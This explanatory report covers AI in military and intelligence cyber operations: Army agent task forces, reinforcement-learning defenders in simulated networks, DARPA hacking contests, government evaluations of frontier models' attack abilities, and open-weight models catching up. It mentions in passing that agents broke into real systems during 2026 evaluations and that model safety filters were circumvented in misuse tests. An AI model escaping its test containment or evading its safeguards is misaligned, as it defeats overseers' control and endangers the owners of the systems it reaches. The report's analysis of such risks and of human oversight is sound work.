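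Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions, including how it would prevent accidental damage. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, had discussed AI in general a week earlier. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command was constantly refining human oversight. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* concerns agents for the Pentagon's own network. In it, Eubank said people were still responsible for every risk and no agents had been "turned loose" to take risks on their own behalf.

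Eubank was describing the command's practice at the time, and ECHOTRIBBLE did not yet have a prototype. His statement is consistent with the tender, but it does not show how much freedom the Army would give the finished software. A person could approve each attack or recall the agent on a network the Army can reach, but that might be impossible on an air-gapped network, so the Army would have to set the agent's limits before sending it in.

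## Experiments with learning agents in simulated networks

Governments also pay for open research on agents that defend networks, and the published experiments show in detail how such software learns. Almost all of these experiments use simulated networks. Trained defenders often do well against the attacker they practised on but far worse when the attacker changes. In a Swedish test on virtual machines running real software, false alarms from ordinary office work led the defenders to disable computers needlessly. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they know of no defender in production use that learned its responses by reinforcement learning.

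### How a defender learns

A common training ground is CAGE Challenge 2, a simulated company network of 13 computers. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, describe a typical set-up. At each step the defender receives 52 ones and zeros, four for each computer, which summarise the machine's state and any signs of an attacker. It then chooses one of 145 actions, most of which apply one of these basic moves to a particular machine:

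- **Sleep:** do nothing.
- **Monitor:** collect alerts about suspicious activity.
- **Analyse:** examine a machine for malicious software.
- **Remove:** try to shut down the attacker's programs on a machine.
- **Restore:** return a machine to a clean copy, which interrupts its user's work.
- **Decoy:** set up a fake service that raises an alert if the attacker touches it.

The simulated attacker starts on an ordinary user's computer and follows a script. It looks for other machines, exploits a flaw in one, gains fuller control of that machine and moves on, until it can disrupt a server that runs the company's operations. One version of the attacker already knows part of the layout and takes the shortest route. After both sides move, the simulator updates the network and gives the defender a reward, which is never above zero in this challenge. The episode ends after 100 steps, and the simulator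 resets every machine.

At first the defender acts almost at random. The training algorithm compares the result of each action with an estimate of the usual result in that situation, then makes the better actions more likely. Bates and colleagues trained each defender for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 episodes, which would produce too many mistakes to allow on a network in use.

An action may have effects much later, so training aims for the highest *return*, which counts future rewards as well as the next one. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give the standard formula, which can be written as:

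Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Gₜ is the return from step t, and rₜ₊₁ is the next reward. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1. The return is the next reward, plus γ times the one after that, plus γ squared times the third, and so on. If γ is 0.99, a penalty that comes 30 steps after the next reward counts 74% as much as it would if it came next.

### How a bad reward makes a bad defender

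Suppose that restoring a machine costs 1 point. An untreated compromise costs 0.1 points a step for the remaining 30 steps, or 3 points in total if later losses count in full. If the chance that the machine is compromised is p, leaving it alone costs 3p on average. Restoring pays only if 3p is more than 1, so p has to exceed one third. (With γ at 0.99, the 30 losses add up to 2.6 points and the threshold rises to 38%.)

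If the designer sets the loss at 0.02 points a step, even a defender that is certain of a compromise loses only 0.6 points by ignoring it. That is less than it would lose by restoring, so restoring never improves its score. Training that works perfectly will therefore produce a defender that leaves a known intruder alone for the rest of the episode.

The opposite mistake produces a disruptive defender. If a compromise loses the defender 1 point per step, leaving it untreated loses 30 points, so restoring the machine improves the expected score whenever the probability of compromise, p, exceeds 1 in 30. The defender will wipe a machine that has a 4% chance of being compromised, although 24 out of 25 such machines are clean.

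Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in CAGE 2, a simulated network, in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*. CAGE 2 deducts 0.1 points a step for a compromised ordinary computer, 1 for a compromised server, 1 for each restore and 10 when the attacker disrupts a machine. The researchers added three important servers, including a database and a login server, and deliberately left them out of the reward. The defender trained on this reward earned the highest score but did not protect the three servers, which were harmed about as much as under a defender that only watched.

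One remedy is to add a bonus for protecting those servers. That worked on a network of 16 machines, but the effect collapsed on the largest networks, which had up to 61. Mujtaba and colleagues had more success with a separate rule that overrides the trained defender when one of the servers is in trouble, although the rule can only react after the damage has begun.

Bates and colleagues found that simpler rewards can work better than detailed ones. One of their rewards gave 1 point when no machine was compromised, -1 when all of them were, and 0 otherwise. In Yawning Titan, a simple British simulator, defenders trained with this reward averaged 2.0 compromised machines, compared with 6.2 for those trained with a detailed list of penalties. In a corrected version of CAGE 2, the best simple reward had a much smaller advantage, 1.29 against 1.41. Defenders trained with it also let the attacker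 disrupt the main operational server more often, 0.28 times per episode instead of 0.03, although the attacker gained high-level access to other important machines far less often. Which defender is better depends on how much that server matters, which a person still has to decide.

Designers can disagree about whether an action is good or bad. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, the human experts' reward function deducted 20 points for placing a decoy, while one version written by the language model awarded 20. A defender's score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the reward function used to calculate it.

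### What governments paid for

The CAGE challenges come from the Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They run on CybORG, an open-source simulator. To encourage researchers anywhere to build better defenders, the challenges give them a shared problem and rank their entries. The first two challenges used a small company network and the third used a network of drones, according to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023).

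The fourth, in 2024, has a more military scenario, in which five defenders protect two deployed networks and a headquarters while a mission moves through several phases. Each defender sees only its own part, some alerts are false, and a restore takes five steps. In tests reported in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025), defenders that did nothing scored −6,650 on average. KEEP, one of the best-known entries, scored −194, and the developers of another, H-MARL Expert, reported −130. Some of the top entries also used rules of thumb written by people, so learning was not the only reason for such scores.

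Britain's programme, Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence, belongs to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence. Dudman and Bull describe the aim of this line of research as fully autonomous defence, with military platforms that protect and repair themselves. The programme produced four training environments:

| Environment | What it runs on |
|---|---|
| Yawning Titan | An abstract map of connected machines |
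| PrimAITE | A more detailed simulation with normal user activity |
| Imaginary Yak | Virtual machines and similar software; not public |
| PalisAIDE | Virtual machines and physical hardware |

The idea was to train an agent in PrimAITE and then move it to PalisAIDE. Hicks and colleagues report "some success" after extensive engineering work, but give no figures. The programme also supported *CybORG++* (2024), which corrected errors in CAGE 2. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, paid for related work at the Alan Turing Institute, as *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges. GCHQ conducts espionage and also protects British networks, so its funding alone does not show which purpose the agency intended the work to serve.

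In the United States, DARPA (2022) announced Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments, or CASTLE, to train agents against skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for long periods. The program's manager, Tejas Patel, said that attackers often understand a network's flaws better than its defenders do. MeriTalk's *DARPA Seeks to Harness AI for Automated Cyber Assessments* lists three parts of the program: building realistic networks, learning to defend them, and working out the routes an attacker might take. According to *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024), separate contractors build the networks and the agents, and the agents' developers must show that the agents work on part of a real network.

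The known contracts are small beside the Pentagon's overall cyber request. Vanderbilt University leads a four-year project worth $6.89 million, according to *DARPA CASTLE*, a web page by one of its researchers. The University of Virginia's *RAMPART* describes a $2.15 million subcontract from Vanderbilt that runs until August 2027. A notice republished by SAM Daily (2024) records a further $5.05 million for the company Five Directions. DARPA's *CASTLE*, the programme's official page, promises public datasets but lists no results, so it is too early to say whether CASTLE has worked.

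The programmes overlap, and in 2024 Dstl, DARPA and Canada's defence department agreed to work together on AI and cybersecurity. Companies also take part. Hicks and colleagues, for example, include researchers from Microsoft as well as the NSA.

### Changing the network or the attacker

Most trained defenders fit only one network. Their inputs and choices have a fixed size, so adding a single computer can mean retraining. Dudman and Bull avoided this by turning the network into a graph of connected machines and giving the defender general choices, such as "re-image the most compromised host". A fixed rule then finds the right machine. They tested the design in CAGE 4:

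| Defenders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | −6,650 |
| Random actions | −5,150 |
| Five standard learning agents | −2,825 |
| Five agents with the new design | −2,773 |
| One agent with the new design, copied to all five posts | −2,048 |

The single agent had the most varied practice, because it learned from every part of the network. The new design also needed to intervene in only 6–7% of steps, instead of about a third. But because Dudman and Bull tested the single agent in the same parts of the network where it had practised, the result shows that one agent can handle networks of different sizes, not whether it can handle an unfamiliar one.

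Changing the attacker can be more damaging. Rice and colleagues rewrote CAGE 4's scripted attacker so that it gained control of machines faster and spent more time disrupting them. KEEP's average loss rose from 187 points to 1,116, and H-MARL Expert's from 136 to 843. Part of this sixfold increase comes from the new attacker being more destructive, so it overstates how much an unfamiliar attacker hurts performance. Still, the results show that a good score against one attacker doesn't guarantee a good score against another.

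### Language models against trained defenders

A general language model needs no practice in the simulator and can give reasons for its actions. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), supported by the US Air Force's research office and OpenAI, tested such models in CAGE 4. Five defenders run by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged a score of −2,547 across several attackers, while five based on KEEP averaged −493. The language models also took 104 times as long, 4,705 seconds compared with 45.

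The language models did worse than no defence at all against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting a few machines. They sometimes misread messages, for instance by confusing which defender had sent a warning. Castro and colleagues had also made the task harder by giving the models instructions that did not explain the scoring or offer the option of doing nothing. They wanted to see how the models reasoned in a realistic situation.

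This is weak evidence about which approach is better today. Each experiment ran for only two episodes, and the models were small for their time and far less capable than current ones. The difference in speed may last longer, since a large model needs much more computation for each decision than a small trained network.

### Flaws in the experiments

Some scores reflect the simulator's quirks as much as the quality of the defence. In CAGE 4, a defender that is still busy with one action cannot start another. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator silently discards the new action, but still deducts a point if it was a restore. The standard observations do not show whether a defender is busy, so KEEP and H-MARL Expert have their own check. When Rice and colleagues switched off the check in H-MARL Expert, its loss more than doubled, even though the simulator carried out exactly the same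 actions and the network was no less safe.

Scores also depend on luck, because the official test fixes the random events in the network but not the defender's own random choices. Two identical defenders can score as much as 14.9 points apart, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard. Training is even less predictable. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a repaired version of its training program, the final scores ranged from −190 to −317. They also checked five published tables comparing defenders and found that none gave all the details needed for a fair comparison.

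*The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* points out that researchers often test agents in the same environment where they trained them. Hicks and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 25 specialists, add that some simulators give defenders "magic" observations, such as a list of compromised machines, which no real monitoring tool can supply reliably.

Having the attacker and defender take turns is another simplification, since real attackers do not wait for the defender to move. When Bates and colleagues made the order of moves unpredictable, the average number of compromised machines rose from 0.9 to 4.5 under their best reward, and from 5.7 to 13.2 under the detailed reward. They also found that an attacker could break into a machine and lose it again within a single step, so the break-in never appeared in the score.

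The research still has value despite these flaws. A fall in losses from 6,650 points to under 200 is far too large to be luck. But many papers report small differences between good defenders, and those may mean nothing.

### From simulation to real machines

Hicks and colleagues describe two gaps between simulation and reality. A simulated network behaves differently from a real one, and the defender's simplified inputs and actions differ from the tools security staff use. An early CybORG experiment used only three computers, yet about a third of the attempts to move trained agents from the simulator to virtual machines failed, according to *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023).

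A larger test took place on a training network built by Sweden's defence research agency. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained defenders in simulation, then let them protect 37 virtual machines from an automated attacker for two hours at a time. Software imitated office workers who sent emails and opened files. The defender could switch machines off or block their traffic, and paid a penalty for the disruption. These are the average costs against an attacker that headed straight for the payroll server:

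| Defender | Damage by attacker | Disruption by defender | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
| Simple written rule | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Agent trained without false alarms | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |

The agents stopped more of the attack than people did, but they did so by disabling far too much. The simulated workers roughly doubled the rate of false alarms, to 3.3% per step for each type of attack activity. Even the better agent had trained with a false-alarm rate of only 1%, which may be why it still overreacted.

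Against an attacker that roamed more widely, doing nothing led to losses of 10,875. The better agent reduced them to 8,597, and people reduced them to 2,875. Only five people took part, so their averages are rough, but the gap is large. In the agents' favour, removing some of the machines made no significant difference to their results. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the method has potential but is still far from practical.

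In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender directly on eight virtual computers instead of in a simulator. Training took three days on one graphics processor. The software learned to predict how the network would respond and practiced mostly on those predictions. Its losses were about half those of two other learning methods. But the attackers still followed scripts, and software still played the part of the users.

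Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, who include Canadian military researchers, write that nobody uses CybORG-trained agents in operations, mainly because real attackers and defenders are not limited to a short list of moves. They added options to patch a machine or unplug it from the network, and their agents learned about as well as before. That makes the list longer, but a live network also has attackers who change their methods in response to the defence, and nobody can reset it after a mistake. (The agents that armies report using on live networks need not have learned in this way.)

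### Do defensive programmes train attackers?

Entrants in the CAGE challenges build only defenders, and the attackers follow scripts. FARLAND, a simulator from the NSA and the research organisation MITRE, also trains only defenders, according to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026). But CybORG can train either side, and that paper describes attacking agents built using CAGE 4 for the stated purpose of testing automated defences.

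State researchers have also trained attacking agents for defensive reasons. *CyGIL* (Li, Fayad and Taylor, 2021) describes a training network, built at Canada's defence research agency, where agents can practise the methods of particular hacking groups. The Swedish test used Lore, an attack program that combines machine learning with written rules. CASTLE's agents were to learn to respond to break-ins with widely available penetration-testing tools, according to Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA to Host CASTLE Program Proposers Day*.

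Such an attacker's usefulness outside the laboratory would depend on its training environment. In an abstract simulator, the attacker selects "exploit" from a menu and the simulator determines whether it works. The attacker may learn a good order of moves, but not how to break into anything. Lore, by contrast, ran actual attacks against Windows and Linux machines.

Defensive research is likely to need more of this realism. Hicks and colleagues recommend training attackers and defenders against each other, because a defender trained only against a fixed script may fail against anything else. This training would also produce more capable attackers, and Bates and colleagues acknowledge that their own work could be misused by adversaries. None of these publications shows an offensive unit using the results. But CybORG is open source, so the governments that support it cannot control whether other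 people use it to train attackers or defenders.

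## Hacking competitions and tests of commercial models

Besides paying for simulated training grounds, DARPA has run two public contests in which software had to find and repair flaws in previously unseen programs. The best systems in the first contest, in 2016, used no technology from AI companies. In the second, which ended in 2025, teams built their systems around language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. By 2026 the strongest publicly known hacking software was a commercial model, and governments were testing it.

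### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA began the Cyber Grand Challenge with more than 100 teams. In the qualifying round, each team's system had 24 hours to analyse 131 programs with planted flaws. Seven systems reached the final, held in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, and had to compete without human help. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the archive of the event, records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, or just under six minutes a round.

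Each system had to keep its own copies of the same programs running. It could submit a repaired version of a program, and it could attack the other teams' copies. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring, which they helped to design. For each program in each round, a team's score was:

availability × security × evaluation

A system's score for each program was its availability multiplied by its security and evaluation scores. Availability ran from 0 to 1, so a program that didn't work earned nothing, however secure it was. Availability fell if a repaired program failed its tests or needed over 5% more time or memory than the original. Security was 2 if no rival broke the program in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation started at 1 and rose by one sixth for each rival whose copy the system broke, up to 2 for all six. A system that kept a program running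 perfectly, fended off every attack and broke three rivals' copies therefore scored 1 × 2 × 1.5, or 3 points.

Installing a repair took the program offline for one round, so the team scored nothing for that program in that round. For a team that makes no attacks, an unrepaired program that a rival breaks in every round earns 1 point a round. Repairing it loses that point once and then raises the score to 2 a round, so the team makes up the loss one round later. If no rival can break the program, the same team loses 2 points by repairing it and gains nothing.

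Rivals broke only 20 of the 82 sets of programs. For the other 62, a team did best by leaving a known flaw alone. Price and colleagues conclude that repairing only after an attack would have scored higher than the strategies teams used. A hospital could hardly adopt that policy, because the first successful attack might shut it down.

The teams also found ways around the measurements. The organisers had padded their small programs with useless data and calculations so that the overhead of ordinary repairs would not look too large by comparison. Some teams stripped out the padding and used the room for general-purpose defences, which the scoring was meant to discourage. Designers of rewards for defensive software that learns face the same difficulty.

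Mayhem, the winner, earned $2 million for ForAllSecure, a start-up from Carnegie Mellon University. It searched programs for flaws, wrote exploits and made repairs without human help, according to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Spinoff Wins $2 Million in Cyber Attack Challenge*. The second and third prizes were $1 million and $750,000.

*ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the winners of DARPA's later contest, names two of the main methods used in 2016. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of slightly different inputs to find any that crash it. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out what value would make the program reach a particular line of code. Neither method requires a system that learns from data. The trade publication Computerworld reported that the contestants applied preset policies, so Mayhem, though autonomous, was not self-learning software in the modern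 sense.

Mayhem also won despite being out of action for most of the last 30 rounds, partly because an idle system still earned 1 or 2 points a round for every program that kept working. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine to enter the human hacking contest at DEF CON, a security conference held the same week. It finished last there, although at times it was ahead of some of the human teams.

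In 2020 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, gave ForAllSecure a contract worth up to $45 million to test the software in weapon systems. This purpose was defensive and fit DARPA's stated hope of ending an "attacker-dominated status quo". The same methods would help find flaws in an enemy's weapons, but the contract is not evidence that anyone used Mayhem that way.

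### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA returned to the idea in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge, which it ran with ARPA-H, a government agency for health research. This time the targets were real open-source programs, including a web server and software for medical images, into which the organisers had planted flaws. The teams could not attack each other. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the final, give the points available:

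| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| A patch | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on another tool's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
| A report linking findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

Most submissions lost value over time, falling to half their points at the deadline, and teams with many wrong answers lost more. A patch was worth three times as much as proof of a flaw, so the scoring favoured defence far more than it had in 2016. The systems still needed some skill at attack, because they usually had to make a program fail before they could check that a patch worked. Only three of the seven finalists tried to patch flaws they had failed to trigger.

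At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). They also found one real flaw, in the widely used database program SQLite. The organisers cut the field from 42 teams to seven, which had a year to improve their systems.

The final, in August 2025, ran for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results:

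| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. They supplied 11 patches for these flaws, all for Java programs, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The results on planted flaws therefore somewhat overstated the systems' ability to repair code, at least in C, although six flaws is a small sample.

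DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a "task" here means any successful submission, including a verdict on someone else's warning. The systems cost $359,000 in total, including $82,000 for language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. The cost per flaw is somewhat overstated, because seven teams were paying to work on the same flaws and the total also covered other useful work. Neither figure includes the two years the teams spent building their systems.

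The top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million from the contest's $29.5 million fund. DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million to help teams apply their systems to important software. All the finalists had to publish their code.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 of credits for using their models, about $1 million in total and less than 4% of the prize fund. But all seven systems used language models to write patches, which older methods had done poorly on real programs. A government agency set the problem and paid the prizes, but almost all the trained models came from companies that had developed them for other customers.

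Finding flaws depended less on those models. A system called BugBuster relied mainly on fuzzing and used language models only in supporting roles. It earned 70.1 points for proving flaws, second to the 79.6 earned by Team Atlanta, the overall winner. Trail of Bits, which finished second overall, avoided the most powerful models and broke the work into small steps that cheaper ones could handle.

Team Atlanta finished with 392.8 points, nearly 80% ahead of Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gaps between teams mostly to whether their systems kept running, and less to better AI. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may have crippled the second- and third-placed systems. The last-placed system stopped working after its main computer ran out of memory. Several of these researchers are from Georgia Tech, which supplied part of the winning team, so they had little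 reason to play down the quality of the team's methods. The ranking is a poor guide to which technique is best, but it shows how much an autonomous system depends on ordinary engineering.

### Commercial models in simulated networks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could do much of what the contest teams had built elaborate systems to do. Anthropic described it as the first AI model able to develop sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself.

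The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

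A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could handle was doubling every eight months. It shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

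These networks were easier targets than most real ones. The model began with access to the network, nobody was trying to stop it, and the test didn't penalize it for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once inside, but that the test can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Repeated attempts also help much more in a test than in a real operation. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. In a real operation the tries would not be independent, because the first failure might alert the defenders, who could then change passwords, install patches or disconnect the machine. A success rate measured on a network that resets after every attempt is therefore a poor predictor of success against defenders who react.

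A further difference is that the people who build a test know that it has a solution. The AI Cyber Challenge gave its systems small test programs that fed inputs into the relevant code, and left five projects that lacked them out of the scoring. Real software comes with no promise that a useful flaw exists, and an attacker may not even have the code. An army would also want to know whether an attack would stay hidden, leave neighbouring systems alone and achieve anything of military value, none of which AISI's count of completed steps measures. (Containing the software can be hard even in a test, and in 2026 several companies' agents broke into real systems during evaluations.)

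The results could also understate what the models can do. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the computing limit AISI had set, and expected further gains beyond it. An intelligence agency could spend more on computing and give the model specialised tools.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations at first and about 200 by June, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

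Some critics dismissed the restriction as publicity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities. It combined about 15 tests, most of them about exploiting known flaws, and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the previous trend. The range of uncertainty was wide, at 3 to 13 months, but even 3 months is a clear advance.

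The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. In May 2026 the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 major organisations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits, about 280 times the total bill for the AI Cyber Challenge final, and an older model with that much funding might have found many of the same flaws. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The program's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

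XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, praised Mythos's precision but found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. The 10,000 flaws found through Glasswing are good evidence that large-scale AI searches work, but they do not show how many of those flaws only Mythos could have found, or how many the partners have since fixed.

### The exercise on classified systems

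Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems during a test, "not in weeks, but in hours". TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* traces the remark to a report in The Economist and dates it to June 11, 2026. No government agency had confirmed this third-hand account.

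An unnamed US official later gave the Associated Press a more limited account. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that intelligence agencies ran the model against their own classified systems in an authorised exercise, and that it found vulnerabilities within hours. The official did not say that the model had exploited them.

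The difference matters because a vulnerability may be hard to use or another safeguard may block it. But the official did not deny Warner's account either. Both accounts could be roughly right if human testers used the model's findings to get in, or Warner may have taken "found a way into" to mean "broke into". Settling the matter would require the exercise's records, which are secret.

Even Warner's version omits details needed to interpret the result, including the number of systems, the help the model received and whether anyone was defending the systems. Classified networks are usually separate from the internet, so the testers probably gave the model a starting point inside, as AISI did. If so, the exercise is better evidence of what an insider could do than of the risk from a foreign hacker.

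It is also a small piece of evidence about who was ahead. If the NSA had already used an equally good tool on these systems, it would presumably have found and fixed the flaws, though it might have had such a tool and kept it for foreign targets. But the NSA also reportedly uses Mythos in its operations, which would make little sense if it had a clearly better tool.

### How long restricted access keeps a lead

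On June 12, a day after Warner's remark, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to limit Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to US citizens. Fable 5, which had gone on public sale three days earlier, was the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with filters to block dangerous requests. The government had learned of a way around those filters. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it temporarily shut off both models for everyone, including defenders in allied countries.

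A restriction of this kind only works while nobody else offers a similar model. The main competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and whose developers cannot withdraw them later. Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI's comparisons, from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), give similar gaps:

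| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, combined index | GLM-5.3 | Closed models as a group | 6–7 months |
| AISI, harder networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 5 months |

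For most of 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months. It thinks the gap has since narrowed but has been fairly steady in recent months. Individual scores can understate the gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat the leading US models on CyberGym, a test that Epoch AI considers close to its ceiling. On ExploitBench, which still separates strong models, GLM-5.3 scored below both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

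Z.ai also restricted access at first, offering GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in August, but by mid-September the weights were public. Fasano and colleagues got around the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated misuse attempts, using simple methods that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had defended restricted release, so it had an interest in that result. But AISI, which has no product to sell, also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

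In June 2026, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting access irrelevant. The cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. AISI is more hopeful and sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Uren and AISI differ mainly on whether a few months is worth having. About five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. That was long enough for Glasswing's partners to find thousands of flaws, though no restriction on Anthropic could have delayed Z.ai's release.

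The head start protects only people whose software gets fixed in time. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned the fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

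## Reported use by armies, spies and state-backed hackers

Most state intrusions stay secret, but several cases of AI use have become public since 2025. The US Army runs AI agents on its own network. The NSA has had access to Anthropic's Mythos, reportedly for offensive work. Hackers working for other states have used commercial and open-weight models to steal information.

None of these accounts comes from a neutral observer. Officials who speak on the record risk their reputations, but they choose what to reveal. A company can see what hackers typed into its model, but it also has a commercial interest in selling its models. Leaked documents, such as those about ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned platform for attack agents, are better evidence of what an army wanted than of what it did. Anonymous officials may disclose what nobody else will, but readers can't judge how much they know.

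| Case | Main source | Best-supported fact |
|---|---|---|
| Task Force Lexington | Its commander, on the record | Agents work on the Army's network |
| Project Griffin | Public tender and award | The Army is paying for a pilot |
| NSA and Mythos | Anonymous sources | The agency had access |
| Claude Code espionage | The company that made the model | Hackers used it against about 30 targets |

### Task Force Lexington

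Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 and revealed it in August. About ten soldiers and civilians build AI agents for specific jobs in the cyber force, such as data engineer or "exploitation analyst". By August, according to DefenseScoop, the command had 17 groups of agents searching the Pentagon's network every day. Others acted as attackers to test its defences.

The command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, described the process in October, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). An agent first practises in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't damage anything important. People check its work, retrain it and gradually let it into the Army's part of the network. By October, the task force had planned a full Cyber Protection Team of agents and was sharing its tools with other military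 cyber organisations.

Eubank said that an agent that makes a mistake "goes back in and retrains itself", according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). This could mean that training adjusts the weights of the agent's model, or only that somebody improves its written instructions. A change to the weights is harder to inspect than a written instruction, which a person can read and withdraw. The change could also affect the agent's behaviour in other tasks.

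The amount of supervision is also a little unclear. Ceder reports that a board within the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, and that each team of agents checks in with a human team every day. Eubank said in August that people were "in and on the loop", and in October that all work was "human-in-the-loop". A person "in the loop" usually approves important actions, while a person "on the loop" usually watches and steps in when something goes wrong. A daily check-in would come too late to stop a harmful command that takes effect in seconds, so protection depends on which actions need approval beforehand.

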